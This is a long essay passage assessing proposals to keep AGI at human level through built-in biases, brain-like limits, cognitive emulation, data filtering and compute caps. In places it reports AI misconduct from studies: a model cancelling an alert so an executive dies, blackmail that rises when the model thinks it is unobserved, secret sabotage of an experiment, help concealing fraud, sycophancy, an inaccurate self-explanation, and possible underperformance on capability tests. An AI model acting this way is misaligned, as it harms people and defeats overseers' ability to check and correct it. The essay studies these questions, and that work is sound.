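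The bias also seems to weaken as models grow. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight models on 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. One question asks whether you would tell the friend to do it, and the other says that the friend is about to do it and asks whether you would stop them. Someone who answers "no" to both prefers inaction to either result. Lee and colleagues count only this combination as omission bias. Its rate was lower in the larger model of each family:

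| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 55.0% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 49.1% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 27.4% | 16.5% |

These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas, because the researchers kept only dilemmas on which an AI model gave conflicting answers when it imitated five schools of moral philosophy. The average rate was about 30% on these dilemmas, compared with about 17% on a random sample from the full set.

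Results of this kind can also depend on trivial details. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers. They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgments did not hold up. Paired questions like those about the deer reduce this problem but do not remove it.

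Even a reliable omission bias would make an AGI safer only where doing nothing is safe. In a deliberately far-fetched test, Anthropic gave models the power to cancel an emergency alert, which would leave an executive to die. Claude Opus 4 cancelled it in 65% of runs. A strong omission bias might have prevented this, since cancelling is an action. But if the alert went out only when the AI forwarded it, the same bias would favour letting the executive die.

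Status quo bias has a similar weakness. An AGI that runs a power grid has to keep making changes to prevent blackouts. And if an AGI had already started something harmful, the bias would incline it to let that continue.

### Deference and the urge to please

Courtesy bias is a known problem in surveys. A patient may praise a clinic to its staff and complain about it at home. An AGI with this bias might be polite, but its supervisors would have trouble finding out what it really thought of their safety plan.

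In language models, the closest equivalent is sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Trazzi and Yampolskiy hoped that courtesy would prevent aggression, but a model that agrees with angry people can make them more aggressive.

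OpenAI had combined several changes in an update to GPT‑4o, each of which looked beneficial. One of them rewarded answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Results on its standard tests were generally good, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* called the responses "overly supportive but disingenuous" and acknowledged that desirable qualities such as supportiveness can have unintended side effects.

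Users may not object to this behaviour. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported later in 2025 that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers higher and trusted it more. A developer who used users' approval to judge whether courtesy bias was working would therefore draw the wrong conclusion.

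The other biases in this group make an AGI only as safe as whoever it defers to. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, 26 of 40 participants gave what they thought were electric shocks of up to 450 volts because an experimenter told them to continue. An AGI with strong authority bias might obey harmful orders from a dishonest manager, or from a stranger posing as one. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes simulations in which AI models followed users' requests, as a deferential AGI would, and helped them conceal financial misconduct.

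Whether the bandwagon effect makes an AGI safer depends largely on which group the AGI joins. Trazzi and Yampolskiy assume that the group is human. An AGI that spends its day exchanging messages with a thousand other AIs might pick up their values instead. Similarly, system justification would lead an AGI to defend whatever system it was in, including a dictatorship.

### Feeling watched

Thomas Gilovich and colleagues demonstrated the spotlight effect, the tendency to overestimate how much an audience notices, by having students walk into a room of people in an embarrassing T-shirt. The students thought about twice as many people had noticed the shirt as really had. However, they knew they had an audience, and the bias does not make people imagine one in an empty room, so an AGI might need a much stronger version to behave well without supervision.

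Anthropic has some evidence of what believing itself observed might do. The researchers repeated a blackmail test 500 times with Claude Opus 4 and told the model to consider first whether it was in a test or in real use:

| What the model concluded | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| It was in a test | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| It was in real use | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| No conclusion | 13.8% | not reported |

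The model was about eight times as likely to attempt blackmail when it said the situation was real. This fits the idea that an AI behaves better when it thinks people are checking, but does not prove it. The researchers did not assign the model's conclusion at random, so something else in its reasoning might have affected both the conclusion and the blackmail. They also warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. Being tested is also different from being watched, since a company can watch an AI in real use too.

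A later result does not show the same pattern. In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, an AI objected to an experiment it was supposed to run. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not. These are too few runs to show a difference, but suspecting a test did not stop the model from misbehaving.

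If the spotlight effect worked, it would make an AGI's aims harder to discover. An AGI that always felt watched could behave well for years and then change as soon as it learned that nobody was looking. The bias also conflicts with the 2018 paper's suggestion of hiding the monitoring from the AGI, because an AGI cannot overestimate its audience while being unaware that it has one.

Developers could instead train an AI to behave the same whether or not anyone is watching, which doesn't require it to hold a false belief about who is watching. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models explicitly includes this goal. The training may fail, but a failure would be easier to detect than in an AGI that behaves well only because it thinks it is being watched.

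### Installing a bias without side effects

Trazzi and Yampolskiy warn that some of the fourteen biases can cause irrational behaviour and that designers must implement them with caution. They do not say how to install a bias or how strong to make it. The chess engine Maia learned to imitate human mistakes from millions of recorded games, but no similar record exists for most of these biases.

The biases could also interfere with one another. Conservatism is supposed to make the AGI keep its first values, while the bandwagon effect is supposed to make it adopt the values of those around it. If these values differ, one of the biases has to fail. Courtesy bias could hide the effects of all the others, because the AGI might tell its supervisors that those biases were working well even if they weren't.

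Research on removing biases gives some idea of how precisely developers can adjust them. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried to reduce several kinds of bias in language models. Instructions that warned a model about a bias worked well against its tendency to choose the first option in a list. For biases of judgment, such as status quo bias, the warnings reduced accuracy by 4.4%.

They also tried activation steering, which changes a network's internal activity while it runs. They gave two models instructions that encouraged a bias and others that discouraged it, then measured the difference in internal activity. Subtracting that difference from a model's activity reduced its biased answers by 26% to 32%. A designer could presumably strengthen a bias by adding the difference instead.

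The side effects depended on the model. Huang and colleagues ran 25 tests of other abilities and found that Llama's scores barely fell, but Qwen's fell by up to 19 percentage points when they steered it away from biases of judgment. The internal patterns for the same bias were also almost unrelated in the two models. Developers would therefore have to find each bias again in every new model and retest its other abilities.

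Lee and colleagues found a different side effect when they tried to reduce omission bias by asking models to consider moral principles before answering. Some models became more consistent, but a lower rate of omission bias sometimes came with a bias towards action, meaning more "yes" answers to both questions in a pair. A developer who measured only omission bias would miss this opposite bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash already had the highest rate of it, at 22.7%, and the lowest rate of omission bias, at 6.3%.

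## Building human limits into the architecture and the training data

Machines differ internally, which makes biases hard to install and also complicates hardware limits. A limit based on measurements of human brains keeps a machine to human ability only if the machine uses its resources roughly as a brain does. Trazzi and Yampolskiy therefore want an AGI's architecture, memory and speed to be close to the brain's.

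### Why the machine should resemble a brain

A machine that worked the way a brain does would gain no advantage from better algorithms, so the same number of operations should produce about as much thought in the machine as in the brain.

This is why Trazzi and Yampolskiy choose the first of Goertzel's three routes to AGI. Developers on this route build neural networks that emulate parts of the brain, such as those for sight and hearing, and connect them by emulating how those parts communicate. They give DeepMind as the representative example. Measurements of human abilities would mean little on the other two routes. Hutter's AIXItl, for example, needs a maximum program length, which nobody knows how to measure in a person.

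The choice is less obvious for working memory. Goertzel's system, OpenCog, represents knowledge as a graph. If each node stood for one concept, a designer could allow only four to be active at once, which is Cowan's estimate for people. A neural network usually spreads each concept across many numbers, and each number contributes to many concepts, so a designer can't count active concepts as easily. Trazzi and Yampolskiy leave limits for the other two routes to future research.

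A brain-like machine could still be much faster than a brain, in which case designers would have to slow it down deliberately. In 2024 Intel built Hala Point, a computer whose chips imitate the way neurons send each other brief signals. It has 1.15 billion artificial neurons, about a hundredth as many as a person has, and Intel claims it can run them 20 times faster than a human brain.

Making the AGI resemble a brain also conflicts with the paper's requirement that designers define the AGI's algorithms precisely. Nobody can yet define a brain's algorithms that way, so a faithful copy of a brain would fail the requirement.

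### How brain-like today's language models are

The developers of large language models did not set out to emulate parts of the brain. A transformer is a stack of layers that share one design, and each layer can draw on any earlier word in the context window, whereas a person remembers the gist of a conversation but soon forgets the exact words. Most models also stop learning when training ends, while a person's synapses keep changing.

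Some research has still found similarities between language models and the brain. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues used the internal activity of language models to predict people's brain activity as they read sentences. For some recordings, the best models predicted nearly all of the variation that any model could be expected to predict. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined such results in 2024 and found that simple features, such as a sentence's length and its position in the passage, accounted for much of the apparent match. Even a perfect match would show only that the two systems carry similar information, not that they compute it in the same way.

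A language model's explanation of its arithmetic can differ from how it actually calculates. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimates the size of the answer while another works out its last digit, and the model combines them to get 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its reply described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. A supervisor who relied on that description would misunderstand how the model calculates.

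Current models therefore fit the 2018 paper's assumption only loosely. They are neural networks, but a limit based on the brain's storage or operations has no clear meaning for them. A supervisor trying to keep one at human level would have to rely much more on testing what it can do, and the tests might miss some of its abilities.

### The case against tying safety to hardware

Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, describe artificial stupidity as "substrate-dependent". A substrate is the physical material that a mind runs on, and the proposal depends on it because designers tune the machine's hardware to match the brain's. They compare it with an approach they call eternal creativity, which comes from Aliman's earlier work. Yampolskiy is thus a co-author both of the original proposal and of a comparison with its rival. The two approaches agree on many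 short-term measures, especially in cybersecurity, but differ on three long-term questions:

| Question | Artificial stupidity | Eternal creativity |
|---|---|---|
| What should regulators look at? | how intelligent a system is | whether it can consciously create and understand explanations |
| What should they do about its abilities? | restrict them | enhance them |
| How should they treat hardware? | match the machine's to the brain's | combine people and machines by function, whatever they are made of |

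The first answer in the right-hand column comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who thinks the ability to create new explanations is what makes people special. Aliman and colleagues call systems without this ability Type I and systems with it Type II. In 2020 they classed every existing AI as Type I and humans as the only known Type II systems. They think people can control a Type I AI but cannot fully align it with human values, because it does not understand human morality well enough. A Type II AI might work out shared values with people, but they could not control it because they could not predict what new knowledge it would create.

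On this view, superintelligence differs from human intelligence only in speed and memory, and people could use technology to give themselves more of both.

If Aliman and colleagues are right, limiting a Type II AGI to human-level hardware would not make it controllable, just as human limits do not make people controllable. They also hold that such an AI should have rights equal to those of humans and that enslaving it would be wrong. Permanently limiting its abilities would then need a moral justification, which weakening a chess engine does not need.

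But the rival approach depends heavily on timing. If a machine becomes a thousand times faster than people this year, technology that lets people catch up in twenty years will not protect them. Regulators also lack an accepted test for conscious understanding, but they can measure a computer's memory.

### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) is a plan to keep AI within human limits without imitating the brain's hardware. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour started Conjecture, a London AI safety company, in 2022. The company wanted AI that would play chess well for the same reasons people do. The chess program Maia would not qualify because, although it often chooses the move a person would, nobody designed the reasoning inside its network or can fully explain it.

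Conjecture describes its emulation as logical rather than physical. Designers would reproduce the steps of human reasoning and could use a neural network or ordinary code for each step. Each step has to produce the result a human mind would logically reach, and nothing unexplained may happen in the background.

Conjecture uses the word "Magic" for computation that works although nobody knows how. Most current AI counts as Magic, and so does much human intuition. The company accepts that a useful system will need some Magic, but wants to use as little as possible and to record where it is. It compares this approach to the programming language Rust, which normally prevents unsafe use of memory but lets programmers mark sections of code as exempt. The marks show anyone checking the program where to look for problems.

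If designers understand the parts, they should be able to predict what the whole system can do before they run it. Conjecture contrasts this with GPT-3, whose users kept discovering new abilities long after its release. Conjecture also wants a system that fails in human-like ways, because laws and institutions already allow for human failures. To check whether a design qualifies, the company suggests replacing the people in any organisation with the AI. The organisation should go on working much as before.

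Whole brain emulation aims at human limits differently, by scanning a particular person's brain and reproducing its activity in software. Conjecture points out that people would trust such an emulation because they trust the copying process, even though the result would be a black box. Cognitive emulation is supposed to be trusted because people can understand the system itself.

| | Whole brain emulation | Artificial stupidity | Cognitive emulation |
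|---|---|---|---|
| What designers copy | one person's neurons and connections | the brain's general architecture and its limits | the steps of human reasoning |
| What keeps ability at human level | the accuracy of the copy | limits on hardware and software | designers' understanding of the parts |
| Human failings | all of that person's | a chosen set of biases | human-like mistakes, with most emotions and desires left out |

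Whole brain emulation is a long way off. In October 2024, researchers published a complete map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has several hundred thousand times as many, and a map of connections alone does not show how strong they are or how they change with learning. An accurate emulation of a person could also become a speed superintelligence if its owner ran it on a fast enough computer.

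### Objections to cognitive emulation

One commenter raised the same problem of speed in the online discussion of Conjecture's proposal, arguing that a single human-level system at human speed does only what an employer could get by hiring someone. A thousand of them running at a thousand times human speed would be far more useful, but the group would no longer be a human-level system, and the proposal does not explain how to make it safe. The proposal sets no numerical limits on speed or copies, so on this point it is weaker than artificial stupidity, which at least limits speed.

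Others doubted that human reasoning can be separated into steps that anyone understands. A moderately strong chess player reported that his good moves come mostly from an intuition he cannot explain, and that AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, seems to play much the same way. If he is right, a program that played chess well for the same reasons humans do would contain a lot of Magic. Designers could leave the intuition out, but the program would play worse than he does.

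Commenters also compared the plan with AI research before deep learning, when programmers tried to write out reasoning by hand and got much weaker results. Conjecture concedes that its path to AGI is slower. One reader guessed that it would take 10 to 15 years and that other developers might build dangerous AI within about five. Another objected that people are not especially safe, so a machine that shares their safety properties may not be either. Conjecture replies that people know much more about the conditions in which human minds work acceptably, though it does not claim that humans are inherently well behaved. It also says that a malicious or careless user could still do great harm with a cognitive emulation.

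The most common complaint was that the proposal gave readers too little detail to judge it. Conjecture had withheld most technical details because other companies were racing to build powerful AI. *A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation*, a reader's follow-up post, also noted the lack of detail. In *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*, a group of readers asked why an AI built from separate cognitive parts should be human-like at all. Conjecture promised a post with answers within a couple of weeks, and someone later asked whether it still planned to write one.

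### What Conjecture built

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) describes the company's design more fully. Engineers would write out a human method for a task and use small, specialised models for the steps that need them. The company promises to avoid ever-larger models, autonomous agents, big black boxes, and training that shapes a system's whole behaviour at once.

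In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (December 2024) set out a five-phase plan ending with cognitive emulation. They had already released Tactics, a platform for programs that call language models, and an "early proof of concept" of CTAC, a programming language. They also reported a fair amount of work on the final phase, but presented no finished system.

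One of their inspirations was Voyager, a program in which GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 controls the game only by writing short programs, called skills, for tasks such as making a chest, and it can use old skills inside new ones. People can read each skill before it runs, stop it while it is running, or study a record of it afterwards. But Leahy and Alfour point out that Voyager's skills became messier over time. Early ones did general jobs like mining coal, while later ones included a program for safely catching exactly five fish.

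A readable program does not make the model inside it human-level. For example, a single line of code can prompt a language model to name a random fluffy mammal. The line is easy to follow, but the model may contain far more knowledge than any zoologist has, and nobody can fully explain how it produces its answer.

Conjecture later sought business partners for Tactics, which it described as "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation". According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, Leahy led the company until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent extinction from superintelligence. By then, Conjecture had produced tools for building readable AI programs but had not published a demonstration that such a program stays within human ability across many tasks, which the safety claim requires.

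### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

The roadmap also describes a way to control what a model knows. Leahy and Alfour would first train an "empty language model" on patterns of language and reasoning but no facts. They would then add facts one at a time and check what the model concluded from each. They judged this too expensive to pursue. It may also be hard to do at all, since a model can hardly learn how people use the word "Paris" without learning that Paris is a city.

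An easier way to limit what a model knows is to remove only the dangerous subjects from its training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed text that might help someone make a biological weapon. They used a list of technical terms to flag suspicious documents, and in one version of the filter they then used a small classifier to choose which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

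The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. At 8 bits per parameter, each of these models would take 6.9 GB, so even the unfiltered ones would fit within the 10 GB that Trazzi and Yampolskiy consider the maximum for a safe AGI. A storage limit restricts how much a model can know, but not which subjects it knows about.

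O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, as someone who downloaded one might. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models could withstand when developers tried to make them safe only after training. A person reading 300 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need about two years to read that much text. But it is only about 0.05% of the amount used in the models' original training, and a well-funded group could afford to train on much more.

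The protection largely failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. A filtered model could use that information to answer questions, and could do the same with search results if it had a search engine. The models lacked the facts but could still read and reason about biology. An educated person who has never studied viruses could also learn from a textbook, but a model can read a long chapter in seconds.

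Developers therefore need to control what the AI can look up as well as filter its training data. Even then, a larger model might work out some of the missing facts from related subjects, and the experiment cannot rule this out because it used small models. The filter also has to recognise the dangerous text. Anthropic tried similar filtering in 2025 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed only about a third of its model's advantage over random guessing.

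Removing training data works better for virology than for persuasion or deceit. A developer can remove papers on how viruses spread and keep nearly everything else. Novels, adverts, diplomacy and ordinary arguments all contain persuasion, so a model trained without them would learn very little about people.

### Memory limits that improve learning

Trazzi and Yampolskiy assume that a human-sized working memory will weaken a machine, but psychologists have long suspected that it may help a learner. In 1993 Jeffrey Elman trained a small neural network on sentences with complicated grammar. It failed to learn them but succeeded when he cleared its memory after every few words early in training and then gradually let it remember more. He suggested that children may learn language well partly because they cannot take in long sentences. Douglas Rohde and David Plaut disputed this in 1999, after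 similar networks in their experiments learned at least as well without the early limit.

Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025) revisited the question with transformers in *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*. They restricted a model's memory early in training and relaxed the limit as it learned. This model did better on grammar tests than models with no limit or a fixed limit.

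In *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction in transformer language models*, Thamma and Heilbron (2025) made a model's memory of earlier words fade, as a person's does. They trained models with and without this fading on about as much text as a child might encounter. The models with fading memory predicted text better and scored higher on grammar tests.

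The models with fading memory did not become more human-like in every way. Researchers often compare a model with people by checking whether the words it predicts poorly are the ones people read slowly. The models with fading memory did worse on this comparison, which Thamma and Heilbron had not expected. But Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues had found in 2022 that limiting how many earlier words a model could use made its predictions match people's reading times better. Evidently, a human-like limit can make a model more or less like a person, depending on how designers build the limit.

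All of these models were small, and the benefit may come from their having little training data. A fading memory makes a model give more weight to nearby words, which usually matter most for grammar. A model trained on trillions of words can learn to do this without the limit. The limit would also seriously hurt performance on tasks that depend on exact details from much earlier in the text, such as finding a fault in a long program.

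But the results show that a designer cannot assume a memory limit will make a machine less capable. AlphaStar's developers were similarly surprised when it played worse with a looser limit on its actions. A limit during training affects what the machine learns, and the machine keeps what it learned if someone later lifts the limit, as Mita and colleagues did on purpose.

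## Whether a limited AGI would be useful, and who would enforce the limits

Bostrom thought it would be hard to find a level of stunting at which an AGI is both safe and useful. Developers would also need a reason to stay at that level while their rivals went past it.

### Safe enough and still useful

In *Superintelligence 13*, Katja Grace asked whether an AI is easier or harder to stunt when it has many abilities that can each be at a different level. One commenter compared the problem to giving people drugs, saying that stimulants affect many parts of the mind at once and often have unwanted effects, while a tranquilliser reliably slows everything. The commenter advised slowing all communication inside the AI instead of adjusting its abilities one by one.

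Another commenter thought that an AGI's many abilities made it easier to limit, because designers could forbid the dangerous ones. The AI would learn nothing about weapons, genetics, chip design or programming, and could still be an excellent household robot. If it escaped onto the internet, it would not know how to attack other computers. A third replied that the ability to understand structured languages is probably part of general intelligence, so an AI without it might not be an AGI. Programming is also one of the skills that customers most want.

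Limiting an AGI to human level would make it less useful, because people often want machines to do things that people do badly. Aguirre (2024) points out in *Close the Gates* that some of the most capable AI systems are narrow and need little computation. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4, and it predicts those shapes far better than any person could. If the limit applied to every task, an AGI with the same skill would exceed it, so its designers would have to remove the skill or let the AGI use AlphaFold as a separate tool. With enough such tools, the AGI would no longer be at human level.

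A machine that is no better than a person at work people already do is still valuable if it costs less. Many companies that pay freelancers $50 an hour would use a human-level AGI that cost $3 an hour to run. But it would be less valuable than a rival's machine without the limits.

### Why one careful developer is not enough

When Trazzi and Yampolskiy's 2018 paper appeared on LessWrong, a reader objected that the plan seemed to work only if everyone adopted it, and that every developer had a selfish reason to make its AI slightly smarter than its competitors'.

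An example shows how strong that reason can be. Suppose there are ten developers, and each can earn 10 units more by exceeding the limit. Each developer that exceeds it also adds an independent 5% chance of a disaster in which all ten lose 100 units each. If the other nine keep to the limit, a developer that exceeds it gains 10 units and loses 5 on average. If the other nine exceed it, the developer's added loss averages only about 3.2 units, because a disaster may happen anyway. In both cases, the developer gains more than it loses by exceeding the limit. But if all ten exceed it, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so each developer gains 10 units and loses 40 on average.

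The developers would therefore all be better off with an enforced limit. The expected penalty would have to exceed about 7 units to deter violations. If inspectors caught only one offender in ten, the penalty itself would have to be about 70 units.

A country that limits AI on its own may be overtaken by others. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States stopped AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A political scientist commenting on *Superintelligence 13* complained that people who discuss AI control write as if "we" would decide what to do. The commenter wrote that, in practice, even one country has several security agencies that compete for money and keep secrets from each other.

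In the LessWrong discussion, one of the paper's authors replied that the limits were a way to contain an AGI during safety testing, and that developers skipping the tests in a hurry was a separate problem. This claim is much narrower than the paper's. A developer could use the limits in its own laboratory without anyone else's agreement, and a mistake there would be easier to survive. But the developer would learn only how the AGI behaves while it is limited, and a treacherous turn could follow once the developer removed the limits to compete.

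Another reader suggested that a slightly sub-human AI might help people build a safe, self-improving one, but was unsure what problems this would solve. The author agreed that several sub-human AGIs could help design safer ones. Scher and colleagues doubt a similar plan, in which early AGIs would research how to align a superintelligence with human interests. They think the problem may be too hard for early AGIs to solve quickly, and that more capable ones would have a better chance but would be more dangerous to build. Limited AGIs would be safer assistants than unlimited ones, but less likely to solve a problem that has defeated human researchers. Their main advantage would be that a developer could run a great many of them, which brings back the danger of large numbers of copies.

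Grace criticizes capability control more generally, arguing that boxing, stunting and tripwires only stall a superintelligence and give people no safe way to use its full ability. She expects that someone less careful will eventually build an AI without the limits, and that it will overtake the controlled one. She therefore compares these methods to slowing down AI research, which helps while people look for a better solution but is not a solution itself.

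She adds that this may be too pessimistic, for two reasons. A controlled AI might be almost as useful as an uncontrolled one that shared its owners' goals, if people handled it well. She mentions a scheme by Paul Christiano for safely getting an unfriendly AI to solve some kinds of problem. Mathematics is a plausible case, because a simple program can check every step of a proof, whatever the aims of the AI that wrote it. A controlled AI might also help people reach a more stable situation, in which an unlimited rival would be less of a threat. Both reasons depend on the limited AI being good enough to matter, and on nobody building a more capable one in the meantime, which is a matter for governments.

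### Aguirre's caps on computation

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, has proposed legal limits on AI since 2023. His proposal in *Close the Gates*, like artificial stupidity, is meant to keep the general ability of AI at about human level. But he would limit every large AI system in the world by capping both the total number of operations that go into a neural network and the number it performs each second when it runs.

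In 2024 he gave example caps of 10²⁶ FLOP for training and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for running. The running cap is ten times Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a brain. In "How to not build AGI", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the caps start at 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for running. The new running cap is 100,000 times Carlsmith's estimate and 1,000 times Bostrom's high estimate of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

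Part of the gap may come from an error. Aguirre estimates that an AI needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to process text as fast as a person. He relies on a leaked figure of 560 trillion FLOP for each token GPT-4 writes, and assumes that human thought moves at about 7 tokens a second. At two FLOP per active parameter, that figure would mean GPT-4 used 280 trillion parameters at a time, more than 5,000 times as many as Mistral Large 4. It was probably meant to be 560 billion FLOP, in which case GPT-4 could keep up with a person on about 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Even the 2024 cap would allow a single system 2,500 times that much.

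The rules for counting, in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, are stricter than the numbers. For each output of an AI system, the developer has to count every computation that could have changed it. This includes the training of every network involved and any earlier AI output that went into it, back to the point where a person made a significant change. Two loopholes in artificial stupidity would therefore be closed:

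- A small model trained on the answers of a larger one has to include the larger one's training in its total, so distillation does not get around the training cap.
- Copies that share their results count as one system, because a computation in one copy could change what another produces.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose no rule like the second. But at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, that rule still allows about ten million copies of Mistral Large 4 to work on a single answer, each writing 100 tokens a second. It also gives developers a reason to have a person edit the copies' messages, because a significant change by a person restarts the count.

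Aguirre would introduce the system in stages. The United States would ask companies to stop any training above the cap, then require them to register large training runs. Any cluster of linked chips that could reach 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing, and the governor could switch a system off by withholding permission. Clusters below that threshold, which is a thousand times the computing speed of a brain, would not need permission. An international agency, similar to the one that inspects nuclear sites, would later take over and could lower the caps as algorithms improved.

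In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre concedes that unless a cap is quite low, it is unlikely to prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society. The caps are meant to stop superintelligence, and for AGI he relies mainly on legal liability. Anyone who built or ran a system that was highly capable, general and autonomous would be responsible for any harm it did, even if they had not been careless, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could avoid this strict liability by showing that its system was weak, which Aguirre defines as roughly below human expert level at its intended tasks.

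This exemption is the closest thing in his plan to a legal reward for artificial stupidity. It gives a developer a financial reason to keep an AGI below expert level even if rival developers do not. But the developer would have to convince an agency or an approved auditor that the AGI is below that level. That depends on tests, which a more capable system could pass by performing below its real ability.

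### A treaty that also restricts research

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

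| Proposal | Training cap | Time a brain would need for that many operations, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Running cap | Running cap compared with a brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, 2024 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 3,200 years | 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 10 times |
| Keep the Future Human, 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 32,000 years | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 100,000 times |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 32 years | none | no limit |

The training cap in MIRI's proposed agreement happens to be about as much computation as a brain does by the age of 32, but it would not limit a model to a 32-year-old's ability. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took only about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and outscored human specialists on GPQA Diamond. The agreement would allow another model of that size if the authorities approved it.

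MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the thresholds are low because nobody knows how much computation makes an AI dangerous. The agreement is supposed to stop progress before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research, so if it worked, there would be no such AGI to limit.

To enforce the cap, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. An H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at full speed would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore do small training runs freely but would have to hide a forbidden one for a long time.

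The agreement restricts research on algorithms as well as chips. Scher and colleagues reason that AI improves through both more computation and better algorithms, so if governments limit only one, the other will continue to raise its ability. They give three ways in which this could defeat a limit on chips:

- Steady progress cuts the computation needed for a given ability to about a third each year. The limit of 16 chips would have to fall to a single chip in two and a half years, and eventually ordinary home computers would be dangerous.
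- A single discovery can do as much as years of steady progress, with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at once.
- Someone might find a way to build AI that does not use deep learning and needs far less computation.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy reached a similar conclusion about a single machine, which is why they added limits on software to their limits on hardware. MIRI's draft would instead control the people who write the software. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that the training runs they approved used only permitted methods. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That small number would be much less reassuring if AI systems could do the research themselves. Scher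 and colleagues also accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that the political will for such an agreement did not exist in 2025.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would limit the general ability of future models, but not how fast anyone runs an existing model or how many copies they run. Scher and colleagues say that limits on running models would need more intrusive measures, and would become necessary if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe.

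### What chips could enforce

Both plans would be easier to enforce if chips could report or limit their own use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated twenty ways of monitoring and controlling computation, some of which are ready now. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and programs that examine power use and network traffic can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy when nobody is trying to fool them. Existing laws rely on weaker checks. The European Union, for example, has extra rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but relies on developers to report the figure.

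Chips that securely count operations and stop at a limit are much further away. In one design, thousands of tiny security circuits spread across the chip each use up an allowance as the chip works. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. In another, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a small second processor supervises the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out the idea. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes its purpose as letting developers prove how they use their chips without revealing how they build their models. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the supervising processor would sit with the chip in a tamper-proof box and monitor every instruction and data transfer. It might count operations, limit the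 amount of training data, or check the model's architecture.

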